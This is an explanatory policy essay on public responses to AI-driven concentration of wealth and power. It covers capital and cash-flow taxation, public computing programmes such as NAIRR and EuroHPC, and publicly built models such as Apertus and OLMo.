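Taxing capital income has the advantage that the tax office does not need to know why a company is profitable, because the tax takes the same proportion of a markup, a scarcity rent and an ordinary return. The government also doesn't have to train models, buy chips or decide which projects get computing time, and people who receive cash can spend it on rent if they need housing more than AI services.

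Today's governments mostly tax labour, however, and Korinek and Lockwood show how little that would raise if labour's share of income collapsed. In their model, people differ in productivity and in the wealth they start with, and the government taxes wages, consumption and capital at constant rates to pay everyone the same transfer. If α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

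(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

When ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise up to 50% of output if the capital share is one third, but only about 18% if it is 80%. American governments now collect taxes worth about 25% of output, so labour taxes alone could not pay for even current spending at the higher capital share.

Korinek and Lockwood's preferred replacement is a tax on consumption. A 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on the wealth people already hold, since someone with $100 can buy only $80 of goods either way. Unlike a tax on ordinary capital returns, a consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary capital returns only if evasion or other practical problems kept the consumption tax too low. For the same reason, they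 would tax AI services that households buy but exempt those that businesses use in production.

These results depend on the convenient assumptions that people can borrow freely and that capital cannot move abroad. The model also leaves out politics, so it cannot be used to assess the argument that owners might block the taxes once they are rich enough. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax would avoid the usual economic distortions, but point out that wealth could still become completely concentrated.

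A consumption tax also fails if the owners hardly consume. In a later stage of Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, nearly all the capital belongs to AI systems, or to a few people who already have everything they want to buy, and these owners reinvest almost all they earn. The government then has to tax the capital directly, but taxing more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital. A different assumption about people's willingness to postpone consumption raises it to about 11%, so the exact figure is not reliable.

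Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership of shares in AI companies as a complement to taxation because the shares act as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but wages continue to provide tax revenue, and if AI replaces workers, the shares should pay well just as that revenue disappears. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council; according to the paper's disclosure, the company had no input into the analysis.

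### A tax that works like a public share

A government can design a tax that lets it share in a company's investments and returns as a shareholder would. Suppose a company invests 100 in a data centre and receives 150 a year later. The tax rate is 30%, and the company may deduct the whole investment from its taxable profits at once (full expensing). The deduction lowers this year's tax bill by 30, so in effect the owners put in 70 and the state puts in 30. Next year the state takes 30% of the 150, which is 45, and the owners keep 105.

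The government and the owners have each earned 50%, since 45 is one and a half times 30 and 105 is one and a half times 70. The tax rate doesn't affect the owners' rate of return. If a company invests I and receives R, and the tax rate is t, the owners contribute (1 − t)I and receive (1 − t)R, so the (1 − t) cancels out. Under an ordinary profits tax, without the upfront deduction, the owners would put in the full 100, pay 15 in tax on their profit of 50, and earn only 35%.

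Economists call this a cash-flow tax. *Cash-Flow Tax*, an explainer on an advocacy wiki, traces the result to E. Cary Brown in 1948 and describes the state as a "silent partner". In *Government as Investor* (2017), Morrow makes the same comparison and stresses that the partner also shares the losses. If the data centre brought in only 60, the state would get back 18 of its 30 and the owners 42 of their 70, so each would lose 40%.

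If investors could earn 10% elsewhere at the same risk, only 12 of the state's 45 is a gain from the tax, because its 30 would have grown to 33 anyway. The data centre earned 150, which is 40 more than the 110 needed to justify building it, and the state's 12 is 30% of that 40. A cash-flow tax captures a share of markups and scarcity rents, but on new investment the state earns the ordinary return only on money it has put in itself. The same is true of a public fund that buys newly issued shares at a fair price. To take ordinary returns that would otherwise go to private owners, a government must either use a tax that weakens the incentive to invest or get shares for less than they are worth.

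In practice, the equivalence requires careful tax rules. A start-up with no profits has nothing to deduct its investment from, so the state would have to send it a cheque or let it carry the deduction forward with interest. Korinek and Lockwood consider it difficult to treat gains and losses equally in practice. They also caution that what looks like a rent may be a reward for taking a risk that happened to succeed. *Efficient Economic Rent Taxation under a Global Minimum Corporate Tax* compares a cash-flow tax with an allowance that lets companies deduct a normal return on their shareholders' capital each year. Both normally tax only rents, but their effects differ under the global minimum tax.

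Voting rights are the most obvious difference between a tax and a shareholding. A government that only taxes a company is a silent partner, with no say in what the company builds. Under British company law, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to the company's constitution. A government might use that power to protect the public or to favor its allies.

Even non-voting shares may change how a government behaves, because it also regulates the company. *Equity as Tribute* (Gans, 2026) models companies that grant passive stakes to the state. One might expect the state to go easier on a company it partly owns, but Gans finds that a company's consent to such a stake does not show that its owners benefit. A government with enough bargaining power can get shares in a heavily regulated company for nothing, and if it can first increase the company's exposure to its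 policies, it can push the price down to the legal minimum. Gans would allow such stakes but cap their size, and would require the state to pay at least what the shares would be worth if it held none.

Seizing existing shares is very different from sharing in new investment, because the state contributes nothing. If the owners have already spent 100 on the data centre and the state then takes 30% of the shares, it receives 45 of the 150 that the centre returns. The owners get 105 back on their 100, a return of 5%. The levy cannot discourage an investment that people have already made, but it may deter people from making the next one. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains that the best capital tax is zero before anyone has decided how much to save and 100% after everyone has, and that real governments always have to act somewhere in between. Korinek and Lockwood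 set aside an explicit levy on existing capital because people would see it as expropriation and reasonably fear another. A new cash-flow tax raises a milder version of the same problem if it applies to the returns on old investments that never received the deduction.

The two also differ in how easily a later government can undo them. If a new legislature abolishes the cash-flow tax after the company has taken its deduction, the owners collect the whole 150 on the 70 they put in, and the state loses its 30. If the legislature instead raises the rate to 50%, the owners get back only 75. A public fund's shares are harder to cancel by changing a tax rate. A hostile government would have to sell them, which brings in money if the price is fair, or give them away where voters can see it.

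## Public computing programmes and how much capacity they supply

Governments have more experience sharing computing time than sharing AI models or distributing company stock. They gave physicists and weather forecasters time on supercomputers decades before anyone trained a large language model, and many public AI programmes still work in much the same way.

### Who pays, who may apply and who decides

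The oldest design is a state-owned machine. European countries and the EU buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Universities, public bodies and companies can apply for free time, though companies must promise to publish their results. A university or national centre runs each machine, and a board made up of the European Commission and the participating countries sets the rules.

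A government can also hand out cloud credits, which are vouchers for time on a company's machines. If it buys the credits, a public agency chooses who uses them, but the company keeps the hardware. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has led since January 2024, combines federally funded machines with company credits, most of them donated. NSF lists $20 million in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud and $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on Nvidia's own cloud. Another donor gave a million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual AI chips, which is enough to run about 114 of them for a year.

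*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how NAIRR allocates this computing capacity. Applicants write a proposal of under three pages for work that involves AI and takes place in the United States. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines or credits, sometimes giving less than the applicant requested. Every supplier has a representative on the committee, including the donor companies, but applicants who want only government machines can ask to be hidden from the companies. Successful applicants hear within three months, have 12 months to use their allocation, and must make their results openly available. Start-ups and small businesses could apply under the 2024 call if they held federal grants, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR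 Program*.

India subsidises private computing capacity. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, data centre companies bid to rent out chips at a fixed hourly price, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. Users apply through a government portal, and the electronics and IT ministry oversees the scheme. By late 2025 the average price to users was about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. This average covers many kinds of chip, so it isn't directly comparable with the rental price of Nvidia's H100.

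The fourth design is a university consortium. New York State and private donors pay for Empire AI, and researchers at its member universities share the machines. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) explains that the state provides funding and relies on the scientists for technical decisions. The state did help choose the location. The computers are at the University at Buffalo, near plentiful hydropower and far from New York City, which already has most of the state's wealth.

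In California's CENIC AIR network, colleges buy and house their own equipment, while CENIC, the state's academic network operator, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center run it for them. A small college can therefore own a few GPUs without hiring specialists to look after them. The network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026).

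In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme to support more consortia of this kind, with funding for up to ten regional hubs, or about $10 million each on average. The money will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, and NSF expects universities, states, philanthropists and companies to supply the computers.

### What the programmes have delivered

NAIRR is the best-documented programme. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Congress set aside $30 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to a University of Colorado summary of the spending bill. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego centre will lead. The award pays for running the service, and GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating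 the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says it excludes buying infrastructure.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as becoming permanent, but Congress has not yet made it so. Earlier in 2026, senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

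*The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's CSET, estimated that NAIRR's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of that capacity was Summit, an old government supercomputer that was due to close in October 2024. Nagar and Eaves still used the outdated figure in August 2025. The machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 include 1,360 chips of the H100 generation at five computing centres. The older Nvidia chips on the list add a little over 400 H100-equivalents by peak speed. NAIRR gets only part of the time on many of the listed machines.

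The table compares NAIRR with the other programmes. The figures for New York, Britain, the EU and India date from 2025 or earlier, so those programmes' capacity may have grown since.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | $30 million for fiscal 2026, plus $35 million over five years for operations | 1,360 of the H100 generation, shared with other programmes | About 900 research teams and educators since 2024 |
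| CalCompute (California) | Nothing in the 2026 state budget | None | None |
| CENIC AIR (California) | Colleges buy their own equipment | 1,044 GPUs | More than 20 campuses |
| Empire AI (New York) | More than $500 million, public and private | 96 H100s at first; 288 newer Nvidia chips announced | Researchers at member universities |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | £225 million for Isambard-AI, its largest machine | 5,448 of the H100 generation in Isambard-AI | Researchers and small companies |
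| EuroHPC (EU) | About €7 billion, 2021 to 2027 | About 24,000 of the H100 generation in JUPITER, its largest machine | Researchers, public bodies and companies |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years, for computing and other work | About 38,000 of many types | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |

CalCompute, California's planned public computing resource, has not been built. The state's 2025 AI safety law called for a plan for it, but the state left it out of the budget in May 2026. An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then set up the planning consortium itself, with the agency's blessing (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*). The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and is due to publish an inventory of the state's computing resources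 by 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the agency recommended making CalCompute a publicly owned and operated facility. Independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems, and a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers would fund it.

California's public colleges and universities are exploring their own AI computing without waiting for CalCompute, while still using commercial AI. The community colleges have asked for $21 million to build a more independent AI network, which they say in their proposal would cost a fraction of what commercial services do. The University of California is considering something similar but has no formal proposal yet. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the university also announced another deal with OpenAI in November to give students ChatGPT. In the California Community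 Colleges Chancellor's Office's *2027-28 Shared Advocacy Request*, the colleges ask for $10 million once and $30 million every year to train people, which is more than they request to build the network.

In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, but in 2025 it promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The EU has moved more steadily, choosing 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These are supercomputing centres with staff to help start-ups and other users. The EU also proposed up to five "gigafactories", to be built with private partners, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

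The evidence is weakest on unmet demand. NAIRR's figure of 900 teams and educators includes only those it accepted, and doesn't show how many it turned away or how far it cut requests. CSET did find that many of the original machines were already near capacity, partly with work unrelated to AI. The EU received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, but those came from organisations that want to build and run them, so they are poor evidence of how many researchers are waiting for chips.

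### The scale gap

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that much power could run about 675,000 of them. NAIRR's 1,360 would need about 2 megawatts. Colossus 2 is therefore some 500 times larger by power, and the gap in computing capacity is wider because newer chips do more work per watt.

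The gap in money is larger still. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate they spend NAIRR's $30 million every 22 minutes, and EuroHPC's average annual budget in a little over half a day. Some of that goes on things other than AI, such as warehouses, but even a quarter of it would be far more than the budget of any programme in the table. NSF's 2026 budget for all of science was $8.75 billion, and the White House has asked for about $4.0 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

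If the 900 teams and educators shared NAIRR's H100-generation chips equally and all at once, each would have one and a half, which is enough for a good deal of academic work. Dahan and colleagues give a sample request for a class of 150 students, each of whom needs a large GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks. The total is 3,000 hours, about a third of what a single chip can supply in a year.

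Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, is also feasible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A university adapting an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to medical records containing a billion tokens would therefore need 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰, operations. An H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that, so 32 chips would finish in about nine hours.

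A public chatbot needs relatively few chips, but it needs them permanently. If a million people each receive 2,000 tokens a day, the service must produce an average of 23,000 tokens a second, and perhaps 70,000 at busy times. If each H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second with a mid-sized model, 70 chips are enough. A model that reasons at length before it answers might produce ten times as many tokens and need 700 chips. On these assumptions, a service for 50 million people would need between 3,500 and 35,000 chips. That is more than NAIRR has, but Europe's or India's programmes could cover at least the lower end. NAIRR couldn't host even the smallest of these services for long, because its grants of computing time end after 12 months.

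CSET calculated that training GPT-4 would take 64 days at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, if the machines never idled. That implies about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. The table shows how long each facility would need for training runs of those sizes, treating every chip as an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

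| Facility | Chips | A run the size of GPT-4 (2023) | A run the size of Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, all H100-generation chips | 1,360 | 15 months | 29 years |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 16 weeks | 7 years |
| JUPITER (EU) | 24,000 | 25 days | 20 months |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 6 days | 5 months |
| Colossus 2, if its power ran H100s | 675,000 | 22 hours | 3 weeks |

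The times in the table are optimistic for the public machines, because NAIRR's chips are spread across five sites and no public centre would turn away every other user for months. A developer also needs computing for experiments before the final training run. The gigafactories would do better than the table suggests because their chips would be newer, but they would also have to match newer frontier models.

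Ellen Zegura, NSF's acting head of computer science, says in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the agency will be "priced out" of the very highest computing capacity and aims for the level below. She argues that researchers at that level still need to be within "shooting distance" of the top, because otherwise they can't take a promising idea from a small test to a large one. That is a sensible standard for a research programme, though it gets harder to meet each time the leading AI companies build a bigger cluster. It is also much more modest than the goal of some advocates of public AI, who want a public competitor to those companies.

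### Do the programmes feed the companies they are meant to balance?

NAIRR's 1,360 newest chips all come from Nvidia, as do those in JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Empire AI. Sitaraman and Parek warn that contracts with dominant suppliers can entrench those suppliers and leave governments dependent on them. They also worry that a government that outsources everything will lose the expertise to judge what it buys.

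At today's scale, public chip purchases hardly strengthen Nvidia. At an assumed $30,000 each, NAIRR's newest chips would have cost about $40 million, which is tiny compared with what the four technology companies spend. Buying 100,000 chips for each of five gigafactories would cost $15 billion at the same price, and more with newer chips. During a shortage, orders of that size would also add to chip makers' scarcity rents. A programme big enough to change who can train large models is therefore also big enough to be a valued customer of Nvidia, which dominates the chip market.

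Some public buyers choose suppliers other than Nvidia. Dahan and colleagues list a San Diego machine with 336 Intel accelerators and a government test site with four rival chip designs. Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which belongs to EuroHPC, runs on AMD chips. A company racing to release a model may not want to spend months rewriting its software for an unfamiliar chip, but a public laboratory can treat that work as part of its research. Buying these alternatives probably does more for competition than buying more Nvidia H100s, although no public programme has yet weakened Nvidia's dominance of the market.

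Relying on donated cloud credits creates more dependence than owning machines does. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" for NAIRR users, without giving a reason, though Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still offering time. A university that owns its chips can keep using them until they wear out or become too slow, even if donors stop giving. Donations also shape users' habits. Nvidia's gift to NAIRR includes software licences for supercomputing centres and workshops for users, and a student who learns on Nvidia's tools is likely to ask for them in her first job.

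India's bidding system spreads the rental business among many data centre companies, which may help smaller ones compete with the American cloud giants, but it does much less about chip supply. China doesn't need American cloud companies, because it has more than 30 city-run computing centres and a national network that researchers can pay to use like a utility. Yet Nagar and Eaves think American export controls may still leave it short of high-end chips for running models.

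These programmes most clearly affect who can do AI research. A chemist at a small college can train a model without working for a technology company, and NAIRR's publication rule means that some chip time, a private good, produces public knowledge. This reduces one kind of power over decisions, but it does almost nothing to the cloud companies' market shares and does not change shareholders' wealth.

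### Lockwood's objections

Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* (October 2024) criticised a paper that urged the US government to build its own AI supply chain, from infrastructure to models. Lockwood had worked in government supercomputing and was then working in the AI infrastructure industry, which gave him a professional stake in the question. He wrote that he was an expert in neither AI nor policy.

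Lockwood's main objection is about staff. The paper suggested that a "mission-driven" workforce might accept lower pay, which he calls absurd because the same people can earn far more at a technology company. Some would have to earn more than the president. Even if the government could pay enough, he doubts that ambitious engineers would stay in an institution that moves by consensus and rarely removes poor performers. He adds that a budget dispute in Congress could leave a data centre full of expensive chips idle for weeks, and that policy papers on AI are often six months out of date when they appear. He thinks the government should continue to fund national computing centres through NSF and the Department of Energy, with contractors and universities running them with help from industry.

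That last point answers part of Lockwood's own critique. NAIRR, Isambard-AI and Empire AI all rely on universities, which can hire more freely than a federal agency, and none of them tries to design chips or replace the AI industry. Lockwood himself was still paid during a government shutdown because he worked for a contractor. His objections therefore apply mainly to a state-run rival to the frontier laboratories, and less to a programme that gives researchers time on shared machines.

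Advocates can also reply that even if the government buys everything, it needs some experts of its own to tell a good contract from a bad one. Lockwood answers that the Department of Energy has outsourced for decades without losing its expertise. That is a fair answer for the Department of Energy, but it is less reassuring for a state agency buying AI for the first time, or for NSF, which lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop.

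He also doubted that public supercomputers were reliable enough for serious AI training, and said he would love to see one at a government laboratory fully train a model with a trillion parameters. Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, has since trained a model with 70 billion parameters. That is far fewer than a trillion, but it shows that a public machine can complete a substantial training run.

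The evidence best supports his complaint that public programmes are slow. Congress ordered a study of a national AI research resource in 2020. The pilot opened in 2024, and the centre meant to run the permanent version received its funding in September 2026. Britain was faster, taking under two years from announcing Isambard-AI to opening the full machine in July 2025. By comparison, xAI says it built the first Colossus, with about 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

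## AI models built or run by public bodies

Most public computing programmes serve researchers, but a public option for AI models would be open to everyone, free or at cost. Companies could still sell their own models, but they would have to offer something people prefer to the public one.

### Versions of the proposal

The best-known version comes from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an early essay on the blog Schneier on Security, leaves chips, cloud data centres and most applications to companies. It argues that wider access would justify a public model even if it were worse than private ones and improved more slowly. In 2024 Sanders, Schneier and Norman Eisen proposed a federal agency for AI in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*. By June 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is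 Good*, Sanders and Schneier offered the public option as an alternative to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the public model as a "competitive baseline" that private services must meet or exceed to win business.

Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, which proposes splitting each failed company in two. One part would develop new models as a national laboratory, and the other would run them like a water or electricity utility. The public would then own frontier models without having to catch up first. But they also say that a frontier model loses its value within months, and they would put the people who build it on civil-service pay, so Lockwood's doubts about keeping good engineers apply here too.

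*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, calls for public data centres, cloud services and models, with engineers employed by the government. It also proposes regulating private AI companies somewhat like utilities. Utility rules usually require a company to serve all customers on equal terms, and some bar it from businesses that compete with its own customers. These rules would protect customers whom a public option can't help. For example, a hospital that has built its records system around one company's model may find it too expensive to switch, even if the public model is good.

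The most ambitious proposal comes from Ezra Klein's New York Times column of 31 May 2026. According to an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein wants a publicly controlled frontier model, cheap computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed government purchases of AI solutions to public problems, and new public datasets. His model would have to keep up with the richest companies in the world, whereas the one Sanders and Schneier propose only has to be good enough for people to use. *The government has no business in AI*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, predicts that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished.

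### How much a weaker model can discipline a stronger one

Suppose a small accounting firm would pay up to $50 a month for a company's AI service and values a free public service at $35. The company can charge at most $15, because above that the public service is the better deal. In general, the most a company can charge is the price of the public service plus however much more the customer values the company's service.

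Now suppose the company releases a model worth $90 to the firm and the public model stays as it was. The most the company can charge rises to $55. The firm is no worse off, since it still gets $35 more in value than it pays, but the company keeps all the gains from the improvement. A public model that falls behind therefore guarantees its users a minimum benefit but does less and less to limit the leading companies' profits. Only competition among those companies, or a better public model, would bring the price down.

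Sanders and Schneier also hope that public models will push companies to behave more responsibly. They praise Apertus, a Swiss public model, for its transparency, its use of renewable power and its respect for copyright, but they don't name a company that has changed its behaviour because of it. A company has little reason to worry about a more transparent rival if few customers would switch for that reason. Courts, hospitals and ministries might switch, and governments could require transparency in their own contracts.

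The case for a public model is stronger when the concern is arbitrary control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. A researcher with a copy of a public model can keep working whatever a company decides, even if that model is weaker than the company's.

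### Why publishing the weights is not enough

Open-weight models already give people copies that no company can take back. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that public bodies still have something to add, because large AI models differ from ordinary open-source software. A programmer with a laptop can use, change and republish most open-source software, but probably can't run a large AI model after downloading it, and certainly can't train its successor.

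Tan and colleagues describe the work a model needs after its first training run. The developer has to train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests, and companies often keep the methods and data for this stage private. Somebody must then pay for inference, fix faults, test for new dangers and eventually replace the model. Tan and colleagues think openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research products whose makers can't afford years of safety work.

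The least obvious gap is in user feedback. Verdegem describes a loop in which users' data improves the service. This works for a company that runs one chatbot for millions of people, but if a hundred hospitals each run their own copy of an open model, information about where it fails stays at each hospital. Even open-source programmers now give this kind of feedback to closed companies. The cheapest access to the best coding assistants usually comes through a company's own subscription and software, which can record how programmers test, correct and accept the assistant's work.

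Tan and colleagues propose four principles for filling these gaps:

- **Public support** means funding for running models, further training and data, as well as for the first training run.
- **Public access** means that researchers, local communities and others outside the big companies can build, adapt and use competitive models.
- **Public accountability** means that governments, national laboratories, public utilities, universities or non-profits host and maintain the models.
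- **Private commitments** are promises by companies about openness, safety and community control, which governments would encourage or require.

The first principle is the most convincing, because it funds the parts that a published file leaves out. The second depends heavily on the word "competitive", a standard that a poorly funded programme could not meet for long. The third counts a non-profit as accountable to the public even though voters can't dismiss its board, so it is looser than the definition of public AI that requires ultimate public control. The fourth doesn't specify what companies should promise or what happens if they break the promise.

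Tan works for both the Public AI Network and Current AI, a partnership that funds public-interest AI, so he has a stake in the answer. But the paper does address serious objections, including that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply, so a public service would only add bureaucracy. Tan and colleagues reply that such access is fragile, and cite Alibaba's withdrawal of the free version of its Qwen Code assistant in April 2026. The example shows that a free service can be withdrawn, but anyone who had the weights could move to another host. The greater risk is that companies will stop publishing new models. A public hosting service can't prevent that, and would then need someone who can still train new models.

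They also concede that Meta and other companies would gain if governments paid for inference, because cheaper inference leaves more profit for companies that sell applications. A subsidy meant to spread economic power could therefore end up with the large software companies. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy research organisation, suggested to Mother Jones that data centres should instead set aside 20% of their capacity for public uses. The owners would bear the cost at first, but they could pass it on to their other customers.

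### What public and non-profit developers have built

Apertus is the most complete example of a public model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They publish the weights, code, training data and methods, which makes it much more open than most open-weight models. According to the project's own page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the model was trained on more than 1,000 languages and is competitive with the best open models of the same size.

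But the model took much less computation to train than leading commercial models. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations, which is 30% of the figure for GPT-4, from 2023, and about one-eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4, from 2025. On H100-class chips at 40% of peak speed, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Staff, experiments and failed attempts would add to that. Konwinski puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

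Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, accepts images and sound and can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as the previous version, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Sanders and Schneier admire Apertus but say it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, also finds that weaknesses on key tasks make it less competitive.

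Ibrahim reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company. Bajour, an online newspaper in Basel, uses it to draft its newsletter and to search the transcripts of the cantonal parliament for politicians who have changed their position. IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that Phoeniqs, a Swiss cloud company, rents out access to it from Zurich and Basel. In September 2026 Proton, the company behind the AI assistant Lumo, agreed to give the Apertus researchers feedback that its users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This gives the researchers a little of the information that companies get from their own customers.

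OLMo is the closest American counterpart, though its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a non-profit, not a public body. Ai2 publishes the training data and code along with the weights. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In August 2025, NSF pledged $75 million of public money and Nvidia pledged $77 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science.

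Download counts suggest that complete openness has not brought a mass audience. Tan and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 3 model had about 170,000 downloads a month in January 2026, while one of Meta's Llama models of similar size had 6 million. That Llama model was gaining more downloads in a month than Apertus gained in its first year. Downloads are a crude measure, since one automated system may fetch a file repeatedly and one copy may serve thousands of people, but these distortions are unlikely to explain a gap of thirty-five to one.

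The most successful public-interest models are narrower in scope. LAION, a non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that match text with images or sounds, which other developers build into their own products. Its audio model had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. Tan and colleagues say that such community-built models equalled or beat similar ones from closed laboratories when they came out. So public resources can produce leading models when the training run is affordable and the model meets an unmet need.

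National projects have mostly concentrated on language. The table lists three European examples.

| Project | Who leads it | Models | Public resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | Up to 40 billion parameters; Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician | MareNostrum 5 supercomputer |
| Minerva | Sapienza University of Rome, Italy | Up to 7 billion parameters; Italian and English | Leonardo supercomputer |
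| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European institutions | Small reference models so far; many European languages | More than 10 million chip-hours on four European systems |

In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani present ALIA as an example of what public money can build, but they warn that a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed or follow its builder's priorities. Tan and colleagues argue that Europe divided its computing among so many separate language models that no project had enough for a frontier model.

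OpenEuroLLM is meant to correct this, but its computing allocation is still modest. If all of its 10 million hours were on H100-class chips running at 40% of peak speed, they would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-4 and 3% of that used to train Grok 4, and the project has to divide it among several models. Tan and colleagues, one of whom receives OpenEuroLLM funding, call the quality of the European models "unremarkable" compared with commercial open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

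Two other organisations try to supply what the model builders lack. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, pools donated computing in several countries and lets people use public models free of charge. It is the main provider of Apertus, so that public model depends on donors to reach many of its users. Current AI began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with commitments of $400 million from governments, foundations and companies. In 2026 it announced AIPotluck, which brings together open-source developers to build a complete set of open AI tools. Cavello describes its purpose as spreading capabilities widely enough that the big companies "aren't the only players in town", which is a different aim from taking a share of their revenue. The initiative is too new to judge by its results.

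### Sharing the cost between countries

If one country can't afford a frontier model, several might build one together. The usual inspiration is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that physics experiments became too expensive for individual scientists, then for universities, then for small countries, so governments pooled their money to build the machines. A CERN for AI would belong to its member states, and scientists from all of them could use it. Most of its results would presumably be public goods, as CERN's are.

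Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN fails on security. Few governments worry about how rivals will use discoveries in particle physics, but advanced AI has military uses, and spies would try to steal the model. Tight secrecy would protect it but remove much of the reason to copy CERN. CERN's physicists also don't have to run a service for the public. Someone outside the AI laboratory would have to turn its models into products, and a private company might do that fastest.

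An Airbus for AI would develop products from the start. European aircraft makers formed the original Airbus in 1970, with government support, because none of them could challenge the American manufacturers alone. The version that Tan and colleagues cite would join many national bodies, each organised as a public utility, in a consortium that would own the models and sell or provide services based on them. This could add a strong competitor to the AI market, something most public research projects don't do. But the original Airbus is now a listed company, and France, Germany and Spain together hold only about a quarter of its shares. Public founders who wanted the public to keep the returns would need to write the ownership rules carefully.

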